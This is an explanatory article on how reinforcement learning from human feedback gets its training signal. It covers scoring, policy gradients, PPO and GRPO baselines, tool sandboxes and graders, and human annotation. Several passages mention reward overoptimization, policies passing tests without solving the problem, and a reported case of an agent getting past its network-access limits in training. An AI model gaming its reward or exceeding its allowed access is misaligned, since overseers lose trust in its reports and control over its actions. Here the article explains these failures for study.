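# The environment in reinforcement learning from human feedback: where the training signal comes from

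## Reinforcement learning for a language model, from score to update

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on judgments of its own output. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, something outside the model gives each response a numerical score for quality, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. Researchers first used the technique on simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes this history and introduces InstructGPT, an OpenAI model. OpenAI later used largely the same method to train ChatGPT.

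In reinforcement learning, the *environment* is everything outside the learner that supplies its inputs and responds to its outputs. A chess program's environment is the board and the opponent. A language model's environment during training is usually just a supply of prompts and a source of scores. A few lines of mathematics describe how a score changes the model, and they already show most of what can go wrong with a source of scores.

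### Tokens, policies and the order of training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that ends the text. The text that goes in is the *prompt*, $x$, and the text that comes out is the *response*, $y$. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole response:

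$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is already a policy, because it gives the probability of each response to a prompt. The *reward* $r(x,y)$ is the number that response $y$ to prompt $x$ receives.

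Reinforcement learning comes late in a model's training. Developers begin with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue a document but is poor at conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models respond to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, fragments of a news chronology and a remark about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

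After pretraining, developers use *supervised fine-tuning*, in which they pair prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses token by token. Reinforcement learning follows. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts in the supervised stage. Its contractors then ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a neural network that scores responses according to human preferences. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and the reward model scored the responses. Developers have since added more rounds and stages, including one where programs check the answers, but they have mostly kept the same order.

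The supervised stage gives the model a particular text to copy, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes its own text and receives only a number as feedback.

### The objective

Training looks for the parameters that maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward. Draw a prompt from the training set $D$, let the current policy respond, record the score, and average over many repetitions. The second term is a penalty on distance from the *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that distance:

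$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved since training began. It is the average, over the responses the policy now gives, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If every response the policy now gives is ten times as probable as it was at the start, the divergence is about 2.3 nats.

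The coefficient $\lambda$ (many papers write $\beta$) sets the relative weight of the two terms. At $\lambda = 0.05$, a move of 2.3 nats subtracts 0.115 from the reward, so it gives a net gain only if it raises the average score by more than that. A larger coefficient keeps the model nearer its starting point. The RLHF Book (the online edition of Lambert's text) says that a smaller one leaves the optimizer freer to increase reward.

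This effect can be large. For a single prompt, the objective has an exact solution, in which each response's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$. If two responses are equally probable under the reference policy and score 0.9 and 0.5, the best policy makes the first about 1.5 times as probable as the second when $\lambda = 1$, and about 55 times as probable when $\lambda = 0.1$.

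Developers want responses that are accurate and useful, and that quality is the *true reward*. The $r$ in the formula is a *proxy reward*, the number available to training. Lambert describes the reward signal in RLHF as "at best a proxy objective". InstructGPT's reward model had learned mostly from text written by the supervised model, so there is less reason to trust its scores when the policy drifts far from that model. OpenAI's researchers penalised this drift "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". *Overoptimization* means that the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

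Published values of $\lambda$ tend to be small. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) tried coefficients from 0.01 to 0.05 and used 0.05 for most runs, lowering it to 0.0325 with larger reward models. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, used 0.04. These values aren't directly comparable across papers, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\lambda$. The RLHF Book notes that many recipes for training models to reason, where a program can check the answer, now omit the penalty.

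### From score to gradient

Computing the expected reward exactly would mean summing over every possible text. *Policy gradient* methods estimate the direction of improvement from samples instead. Leave the KL term aside and take a single prompt, for which the expected reward is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$. Changing $\theta$ changes the probabilities, but it leaves the score of any given text where it was. The gradient, the direction in parameter space along which the expected reward rises fastest, is therefore

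$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The last step uses the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ to turn the sum into an average over the policy's own responses, which we can estimate by sampling.

In practice, the algorithm samples some responses and obtains a score for each. For each response, it then uses backpropagation to compute $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the change in parameters that would make that response more probable. This gradient is a sum over the response's tokens. The algorithm multiplies each gradient by the response's score, averages the results, and takes a small step in that direction. It then repeats the process with fresh samples from the updated model. Samples from the current policy are called *on-policy*,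 and the derivation assumes that all samples are of this kind.

The score is a multiplier in the update, and the algorithm never differentiates it. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, conclude that any type of reward function will therefore work. Supervised learning is more restricted, because the algorithm has to compute how a slight change in the model's output would change the loss. A contractor's opinion has no derivative with respect to a word, and neither does the fact that a piece of code passed its tests, but a policy gradient can use both. The score can therefore come from a person, a program, a reward model, or another language model acting as a judge. The *feedback channel* is the whole path by which a judgment of quality becomes a reward.

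This freedom makes the updates noisy, because a handful of samples has to stand in for all possible texts. If every score happens to be positive, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled response, including the bad ones. The bad ones become less likely only because the good ones are pushed up more and the probabilities have to sum to one. That works out over thousands of samples, but it may well not over four.

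The standard remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b$, roughly the score one would expect for this prompt, and to multiply by the difference $r-b$, the *advantage*. Responses that beat the baseline then become more probable and those that fall short become less so. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

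for any $b$ that does not depend on the sampled response. A good baseline cuts the noise and costs nothing in accuracy.

### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and the policy produces one clear and correct explanation, two passable ones and one wrong one. A scorer gives them 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The baseline subtracted from each score is the mean, 0.5. Many implementations also divide the result by the group's standard deviation. The squared deviations are 0.16, 0, 0 and 0.16, which average 0.08, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.08, or about 0.283.

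| Response | Score | Advantage | Advantage divided by 0.283 | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear and correct | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.41 | more probable |
| B, passable | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | none |
| C, passable | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | none |
| D, wrong | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.41 | less probable |

B and C contribute nothing to the update, acceptable as they are. (Their probabilities may still shift a little, because all responses share the same parameters.)

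Adding 10 to every score gives 10.9, 10.5, 10.5 and 10.1. The mean becomes 10.5, and the advantages are still +0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4, so the absolute level of a score doesn't affect the update here. The update makes a response that scores 0.5 more likely if the mean score is below 0.5 and less likely if it is above.

If all four responses score the same, whether that score is 0.9 or 0.1, every advantage is zero. The reward term then contributes nothing to the update, and the computation used to generate the responses is wasted. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does. A theorem generalizes the link between equal scores and a lack of learning by relating the speed of learning to the variance of the reward.

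Dividing by the standard deviation is disputed. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 also come out at ±1.41, so a spread of 0.02, which could easily be random error in the scorer, changes the model as much as a spread of 0.8. The RLHF Book reports a 2025 proposal by Liu and colleagues to drop the division because it gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all the responses are right or nearly all are wrong. The book also notes a drawback of dropping it. If one of 64 sampled answers to a hard problem is correct and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the correct answer has an advantage of about 7.9 with the division and 0.98 without it. That answer may be the most useful sample in the batch, so it isn't obvious that its weight should be reduced.

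### How PPO and GRPO set the baseline

Most experiments in this field use one of two algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains a second network, the value model, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. It uses that prediction as the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their mean score as the baseline, as in the example above.

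GRPO was designed partly to save computation and memory. A value model is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when only the last token of a response receives a score. The group mean needs no extra network, but it does need more samples, and DeepSeekMath drew 64 for each question. The group mean also slightly violates the condition that the baseline must not depend on the response, since each score is included in its own baseline. Averaging only the *other* responses' scores removes this dependence. In a group of four, that change only multiplies every advantage by 4/3, so A's becomes 0.53 instead of 0.4.

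Both algorithms also use clipping to limit how far a single batch can move the policy. They compute the ratio of each token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced the samples. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once this ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, and a token with a negative advantage stops contributing once it falls below $1-\varepsilon$. A typical $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. Clipping restrains the policy relative to the model of a few steps ago, which changes during training, whereas the KL penalty pulls it toward a reference policy that usually stays fixed for the whole run.

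*ReMaRL* (2026) explains that GRPO, in its usual form, gives every token in a response the same advantage. If response A opens with an empty compliment and then explains the scattering of light properly, the compliment gets the same +1.41 as the explanation. The compliment's credit averages out over many samples if compliments appear as often in bad answers as in good ones, but not if the scorer gives higher scores to answers that contain them. PPO's value model can assign different credit to different tokens, but it learned its predictions from the same scores.

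Suppose the scorer had mistakenly given 0.1 to A and 0.9 to D. Every step above would run the same way with the signs exchanged, and the model would become more likely to give the wrong explanation. Nothing else in the loop could correct the error, because during reinforcement learning all the information about which responses are good comes through the score. The KL penalty would slow the change, since the reference policy preserves what pretraining and fine-tuning taught, but it penalizes a move toward a bad answer as much as an equal move toward a good one.

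## Why the environment is abstract, and what tools add to it

Most reinforcement learning before language models dealt with problems in which actions change the environment, such as moving a robot's leg or removing a piece from a board. The standard description of such a problem is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward, and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

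*Training Overview*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF Book, illustrates this with CartPole, a classic test problem in which a cart on a track has to balance a hinged pole. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) specifies the same parts for a language model.

| Part | CartPole | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | position and speed of the cart, angle and angular speed of the pole | the prompt and all tokens written so far |
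| Action | push left or push right | the next token |
| Transition | the physics of cart and pole | append the token to the text |
| Starting state | pole close to upright | a prompt from the training set |
| Reward | typically 1 for each step the pole stays up | a score for the finished response |

Suppose the text so far is "Why is the sky blue? Sunlight" and the policy draws the token "scatters". With probability 1, the next state is the same text with "scatters" added to the end. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has 50,257 tokens to choose from, while CartPole has only two actions, pushing the cart left or right. But nothing outside the model affects what happens next.

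The probability of a whole episode $\tau$ (a sequence of states and actions from start to finish) shows how much is missing. In general it is

$$p(\tau)=\rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\;p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states. For text, every transition factor $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ equals 1. The product reduces to $\rho_0(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$, which leaves only the prompts and the reward for a developer to supply. Xiao and Zhu accordingly describe a language model's environment as "less about a physical or virtual space" and more about the framework in which the model receives feedback.

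Software for this kind of training can be correspondingly thin. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.envs* contains a class, LLMEnv, that presents text generation as a reinforcement learning environment. Its step function joins the model's output to the existing text. Its reset function can load the next prompt from a dataset, and the episode ends when the end-of-text token appears. By default the class writes no reward at all, and if the developer switches the reward on, it writes zeros. The developer has to attach the real scorer separately. (PyTorch has since deprecated the class in favour of one called ChatEnv.)

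### From simulators to text

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies to control robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and to play Atari games. The simulator still computed the result of every action, but the researchers hid its reward from the learner. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model trained on those choices supplied the score instead.

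With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Atari was harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the policies improved substantially on most of the seven games, but on Qbert the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. The researchers also trained a one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time. The backflip was a better demonstration of the method, because it's hard to see how anyone would write a formula for a good one.

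The simulator also guided the policy in ways other than its reward. In many environments, an episode ends when the robot falls over or the player's character dies. Christiano and colleagues found that these endings reveal information about the task even when the reward is hidden, so they removed them. In the robot tasks, they replaced the endings with a penalty that the policy had to learn about like the rest of the reward. They also dropped the original tasks' penalty on large joint torques, because a person watching a video can't see torque. After these changes, the policy's only guidance about what to do was human feedback, which covered only what a person could see.

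One of their tests shows how a simulator helps when the reward model's score is wrong. They collected all the comparisons at the start of training (using simulated labels) instead of throughout. The resulting reward model captured only part of the goal, and on Pong the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. Its rallies repeated the same sequence of shots indefinitely. The researchers could diagnose this easily by comparing the reward model's score with the game's own.

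*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text, where there was no simulator. In its style tasks, each episode began with the software drawing a passage of 32 to 64 tokens from a collection of books. A version of GPT-2 then wrote 24 more tokens, and the episode ended with a reward model scoring the result for positive sentiment or vivid description. A training run had two million episodes, and the reward model for each style was trained on about 5,000 human choices.

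Text has no built-in score like Pong's, so Ziegler and colleagues created one to check their method against a known answer. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews and treated its estimate of positivity as the true reward. A simulated labeller then chose whichever continuation the classifier rated highest. With 20,000 to 60,000 such choices, the policy did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier. This was good evidence that the optimization worked, but it couldn't show that a real person's choices capture what makes a text good. The researchers warned that evaluating a model with the same labellers who trained it can't show this either.

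Ziegler and colleagues also found a new use for the KL penalty. They asked people to judge only the style of the continuations and relied on the penalty to keep them coherent and on topic. Physics prevents a simulated robot from making impossible movements, however much reward those movements would earn. A language model can produce any string of tokens, and a policy that pursued positive sentiment without restraint would write incoherent prose. The penalty for departing from the reference policy provided part of the constraint that physics provides in a simulator.

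### One action or many

A simpler way to describe the same training is as a *contextual bandit* (named after the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine). The learner receives a context, takes a single action and gets a reward, and then the episode ends. For a language model, the context is the prompt and the action is the entire response. Lambert's chapter presents RLHF this way, with a prompt and its completion as a full episode.

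Whether a 500-token response counts as one action or 500 often makes no difference to training. Either way, the gradient for the response is a sum over its tokens. Both descriptions give the same objective and the same basic policy gradient if transitions are deterministic, the only reward comes at the end, and there is no discounting.

The condition on discounting matters because discounting would make a response's reward depend on its length. In many reinforcement learning problems, each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so early rewards are worth more than late ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a score at the end of a 50-token response would keep about 61% of its value, and the same score at the end of a 500-token response would keep about 0.7%. The short response would be worth about 92 times as much, even though both received the same score.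 Implementations of RLHF therefore usually set $\gamma = 1$.

The descriptions come apart once an algorithm estimates the value of an unfinished response, as PPO does with its value model. PPO needs a reward at every token, and the scorer supplies only one. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, set out how open-source implementations fill the gap:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}-\lambda\log\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} & \text{if } t<T\\[2ex] r(x,y)-\lambda\log\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} & \text{if } t=T\end{cases}$$

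RLHF applies a KL penalty at every token but gives the reward for quality only at the last one. Rafailov and colleagues call this a contradiction, because the reward is for the whole response as a single action, while the optimization runs token by token.

The practical difficulty is *credit assignment*, working out which actions led to the reward. If one wrong number lowers the score of a 500-token answer, the algorithm can only identify the error by comparing many responses that contain it with many that don't.

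Zhong and colleagues prove that scoring each token separately can reduce the number of responses a learner needs to try. Let $A$ be the number of possible tokens and $H$ the length of a response. They define the reward of a response as its log-probability under some very capable model, and assume that at least one response has a probability of $A^{-\xi}$ or more under that model. A learner that gets only the total reward for each response may need to try all $A^H$ possible responses to find the best one, while a learner that gets a separate score for each token needs to try at most $A^{\min\{\xi+1,\,H\}}$.

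Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, responses are 20 tokens long, and $\xi = 4$, so the best response has a probability of at least 1 in 16. A learner could need 1,048,576 trials with scores for whole responses, but at most 32 with token scores. Token scores reduce the number of trials because they let the learner discard unlikely beginnings. If the probability of the first few tokens is below 1 in 16, no continuation can be the best response.

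The theorem probably overstates the practical gap by a lot. It concerns a learner that searches blindly, whereas RLHF starts from a model that already writes sensible text and that generalizes from one response to similar ones. It also assumes that accurate token scores exist, and collecting them from people is difficult. (What would it mean to rate the word "the" in the middle of a sentence?)

Rafailov and colleagues show that one can extract token scores from judgments of whole responses. They write $V^*(s)$ for the most that a policy can expect to earn from state $s$ onward, after paying the KL penalty, and derive for the optimal policy $\pi^*$

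$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

The right-hand side is the immediate reward for a token plus the change the token makes to future prospects. The left-hand side can be computed from only the probabilities that two language models assign to the token. If a good policy makes a token much more probable than the reference policy does, that token must have improved the outlook. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, therefore gives a score for each token even though its labels cover only whole responses.

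These scores don't determine how much credit each token deserves, because many ways of dividing the credit lead to the same optimal policy. For example, adding $\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ to the token rewards, where $\Phi$ is any function of the text so far, doesn't change which policy is optimal.

The scores seem useful in training. Zhong and colleagues trained a model with DPO, took its log-probability ratios as token rewards, and ran PPO on those rewards together with a score for the whole response. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this method beat ordinary PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of chat responses. It matched PPO's performance with an eighth of the data. Language models grade both benchmarks, so any faults in their grading also affect the comparison. Zhong and colleagues cite Li et al. (2023) and Ahmadian et al. (2024),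 who draw the opposite lesson from the same mismatch. They argue that PPO's techniques for many-step problems are a poor fit when transitions are certain and the reward covers the whole response, and that simpler policy gradient methods do better.

### Conversations with users

Neither description fits a conversation very well, because a conversation has a second participant, the user, whose replies the model can't compute. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling of Search and Learning* that the next state in a dialogue is random because users are unpredictable, whereas when a model works through a mathematics problem, the text so far and the model's own output determine each next state.

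Standard training avoids the problem by leaving the user out. The prompt can contain the earlier turns of a recorded conversation, the policy writes one more reply, the scorer scores it, and the episode ends before anyone answers. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, object that developers of systems such as ChatGPT learn a reward function for a task with many turns and then use it as though each turn stood alone. That amounts to a discount factor of 0 between turns. (It doesn't conflict with the $\gamma = 1$ above, which applies between the tokens of a single reply.)

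A user with diabetes might ask for a diet plan without mentioning her condition. An annotator comparing a complete plan with a reply that asks about medical conditions might well prefer the plan, because it may look more helpful. The question would have made the next reply far better, but training that stops after one reply gives it no credit for that.

Knox and colleagues also suggest an interpretation under which the practice is sound. People may judge a reply by how much worse it leaves things than the best available alternative, counting all later consequences, rather than by its immediate benefit. The function learned from such judgments is then an *optimal advantage function*, which already accounts for the future, so a policy can choose the highest-scoring reply at each turn. Under this interpretation, an annotator who sees the point of the question about medical conditions will prefer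 it, and a discount factor of 0 does no harm.

The disagreement depends on whether annotators can foresee how a conversation will go. Knox and colleagues tested their analysis on small grid worlds with computer-generated preferences, so their results don't show whether annotators can do this for chat. Annotators can probably foresee the effect of an obvious clarifying question, but not an effect that appears ten turns later, such as a user gradually becoming overconfident because the model constantly agrees.

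### Free resets and missing consequences

An environment made of text has the advantage that restoring a state only requires copying a string. A policy can therefore answer the same prompt many times from exactly the same starting point, as GRPO requires, and the TorchRL class has a setting that repeats each prompt for this purpose. The shared starting point also makes a choice between two responses easier to interpret. Christiano and colleagues did not assume that they could return a simulator to an arbitrary state, so the two clips in a comparison generally began in different situations, and a robot that seemed to move better might only have started from a better position.

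Sampling is also easy to run in parallel because episodes never interact. Ziegler and colleagues processed 512 or 1,024 episodes in each batch. Appending a token is also exactly what happens when people use the model, so there is no inaccurate simulation of physics, although the prompts may still differ from what users ask.

A drawback of this abstract environment is that no physical consequence limits how far the policy can exploit a wrong score. If a faulty scorer gives CartPole extra reward for tilting the pole, physics limits the gain, because the pole soon falls, the episode ends, and the policy loses all the reward it would have earned later. In RLHF, a reward model might give high scores to confident statements about drug doses, whether or not they are right. The environment appends a false dose to the text just as it would a correct one, no patient takes the drug, and the next prompt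 is about something else. The policy can exploit this fault as far as the KL penalty allows.

A simulator offers only partial protection. The endless rallies in Pong were legal play, so the game's physics allowed them. But a simulator keeps a record of what happened, which a person can inspect without relying on the scorer. A response about drug doses contains only the claim, so the reader needs outside knowledge to check it.

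### Sandboxes, harnesses and graders

Developers now train many language models to use tools that run programs, search the web or edit files. Lambert's chapter describes how coding agents, models that carry out programming tasks over many steps, changed the usual training recipe. For several recent models, developers first trained separate specialists, each with extensive reinforcement learning in its own domain, and then trained one final model to combine their skills. Kimi K3, released in 2026, had nine specialists, while Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each had more than ten.

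The environment for an agent of this kind has three main parts. The *sandbox* is an isolated computer, usually a software container, with its own files and programs. The *harness* is the software that detects a command in the model's output, runs it in the sandbox, and adds the result to the text. The *grader* computes the reward, typically by inspecting the sandbox at the end.

These parts restore the transition factor that had dropped out of the probability of an episode. Write $h_k$ for the text before the model's $k$-th turn, $y_k$ for what the model writes in that turn, $z_k$ for the contents of the sandbox, and $o_k$ for the output that comes back. Then

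$$p(\tau)=\rho_0(x,z_1)\prod_{k}\pi_\theta(y_k\mid h_k)\;p(o_k,z_{k+1}\mid z_k,y_k)$$

The model receives only $h_k$ and can't see $z_k$ directly, so it has to run commands to find out what the files contain. A live user would take the same place in the formula, with their state of mind as $z_k$ and their answer as $o_k$.

Learning still works by the policy gradient. Xiao and Zhu's derivation splits the gradient of an episode's log-probability into a part for the policy and a part for the environment's dynamics, and the second part is zero because the dynamics don't depend on the model's parameters $\theta$. So for a tool-using agent, the update should cover the tokens the model wrote and skip those a tool returned. The tool's output still affects training, since everything the model writes afterwards depends on it.

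In 2025, Jain, Singh and colleagues published R2E-Gym, a collection of more than 8,000 programming environments that shows how developers can create a task and its reward together from a project's history. The researchers start from a commit, a recorded change to an open-source project, and set up a container with the code as it stood just before that change. This is the starting state. A language model then writes the task, a description of the problem that the change solved. The reward comes from tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new.

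Agentica and Together AI used about 4,500 of these tasks in 2025 to train the agent DeepSWE with a variant of GRPO. An episode begins with the problem description and the old code. The policy can search and edit the files, run shell commands, and declare the work finished. It might look for the function named in the description, run it on an example to reproduce the error, change a line, and run it again. When it finishes, the grader runs the tests. The reward is 1 if the code passes them within a time limit and 0 otherwise.

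With tools, the environment can return evidence that the policy's claim is false. If the policy writes that a function handles empty lists, then runs it on one and it fails, an error message appears in the policy's context, regardless of how a scorer would have rated the claim. The policy can then correct the mistake in the same episode. If checking leads to more passed tests, training rewards it.

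The error message doesn't change the reward, though. An episode gets 1 if its final patch passes the tests, even after many failed commands, and a careful patch that fails a badly written test gets 0. A policy can also find ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. Credit assignment becomes harder because a single number covers dozens of commands as well as thousands of tokens. Zeng and colleagues point out that one can define an action as a token, a step or a whole solution, and for agents the step is a natural unit, since the environment responds after each one. But a grader that checks only the final code doesn't score individual steps.

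Tools also remove some of the advantages of pure text. Restoring a state requires rebuilding a container with all its files, and sampling many attempts in parallel requires running a container for each. If the task involves a live website or another outside service, the developer may not be able to restore the state at all.

In pure text generation, the policy also could not act on anything outside the episode, because its output went only to a scorer. A policy with a shell and a network connection can act on systems that the designers never meant to include. The Press Trust of India reported in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent in a training run had got past the limits on its network access. Developers of such environments therefore have to keep the policy inside the environment as well as design it.

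## Human annotators: what they are asked and how much they can judge

No program can check a letter of condolence for tact as a test suite checks a patch, so developers pay people, called *annotators* or *labelers* in papers, to judge the policy's responses to requests like this. The training signal they provide depends on who they are, what the developer asks them, and how much of their answers the developer keeps.

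### From instructions to a stored label

OpenAI documented its procedure for InstructGPT in unusual detail in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked responses, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its researchers on the flags and rankings, so it was partly selecting people who already judged as the researchers did. Of the 19 labelers who answered a voluntary survey, about half described themselves as Southeast Asian, 17% were American, and three quarters were under 35.

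The paper's screenshots show one task, in which a customer has asked for a summary of a news article and the policy has written several, all about parrots. One summary reports that parrots mimic human speech, and another that they understand numbers up to six. The labeler first grades each summary on its own from 1 to 7 and answers yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it fails to follow the instruction or gives harmful advice. The labeler then ranks all the summaries from best to worst. The interface encourages ties between summaries of similar quality.

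Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Software broke each ranking into pairs, which gives 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. About 33,000 prompts would therefore yield between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before OpenAI dropped the ties. Each remaining record holds a prompt, two responses and a mark for the preferred one. The reward model learned only from these records and never received the grades from 1 to 7 or the labelers' reasons for preferring one response.

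What a preference means depends on the instructions labelers receive. While collecting training data, OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it reversed the order. The same labeler could therefore prefer a detailed answer with a small falsehood during training-data collection and reject it during evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged the mismatch. Putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in training would have required deciding when the model should refuse a request, which OpenAI left for later work.

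Early in the project, OpenAI asked labelers to mark whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. Labelers also had to guess from the prompt alone what the customer wanted. They marked about 8% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous.

### What each form of feedback records

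Ranking is only one of the things a developer can ask for.

| Form | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two responses | which is better | the size of the gap, and whether both are good or both bad |
| Graded comparison ("A is much better") | the order and a rough gap | absolute quality |
| Rating of one response, say 1 to 5 | absolute quality | differences between responses with the same grade |
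| Ranking of several responses | many pairs at once | the gaps |
| Written correction or comment | what is wrong and how to fix it | a number that training can use directly |
| Users' reactions | how the response went down with the person who asked | the reason, and the views of users who don't react |

In the RLHF Book, Lambert says annotators commonly compare responses, usually on a graded scale. Some early work used an eight-point scale, which has no middle value and so forces a choice. Developers typically reduce the grade to a plain preference before training, which discards the annotator's estimate of how much better one response is.

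Ranking takes less work per pair than comparing each pair separately, but the resulting pairs carry overlapping information. Nine responses form 36 pairs but can be ordered in only 362,880 ways, so a full ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits, roughly half of what 36 independent choices could carry. A single mistake can also reverse several pairs. If a labeler accidentally puts the best of nine responses last, eight pairs come out backwards.

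In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested the common assumption that comparing is easier than rating, and therefore more reliable. Sixteen students rated 800 machine translations from German to English on a scale of 1 to 5, and fourteen others chose between the same translations in pairs. The researchers repeated some items to check whether people agreed with themselves. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

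Agreement between people was poor for both tasks, at 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for pairs. Individuals were more consistent with themselves on pairs (0.51 against 0.40), though with so few participants the difference could be chance. Unlike pairs, ratings let the researchers correct for strict and lenient raters. If one person rates three translations 4, 4 and 5 and another rates them 2, 2 and 3, their ratings match once each person's average is subtracted. This kind of correction raised agreement on ratings to 0.28. Ratings also produced better reward models than pairs did.

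That result goes against the usual preference for comparisons, but it comes from 800 translations and a few dozen students. Raters also share a fairly clear idea of what a 5 looks like in translation. That is harder to define for a short story or a piece of advice, and two responses that both deserve a 3 may still differ in a way that raters would notice if they compared them directly.

Written feedback carries the most information per judgment. *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, gives the example of a comment that a response is helpful but could be more concise. A preference label can't separate those two points. Labelers can also judge each point separately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a 2022 proposal to give labelers several written rules and collect a preference for each rule.

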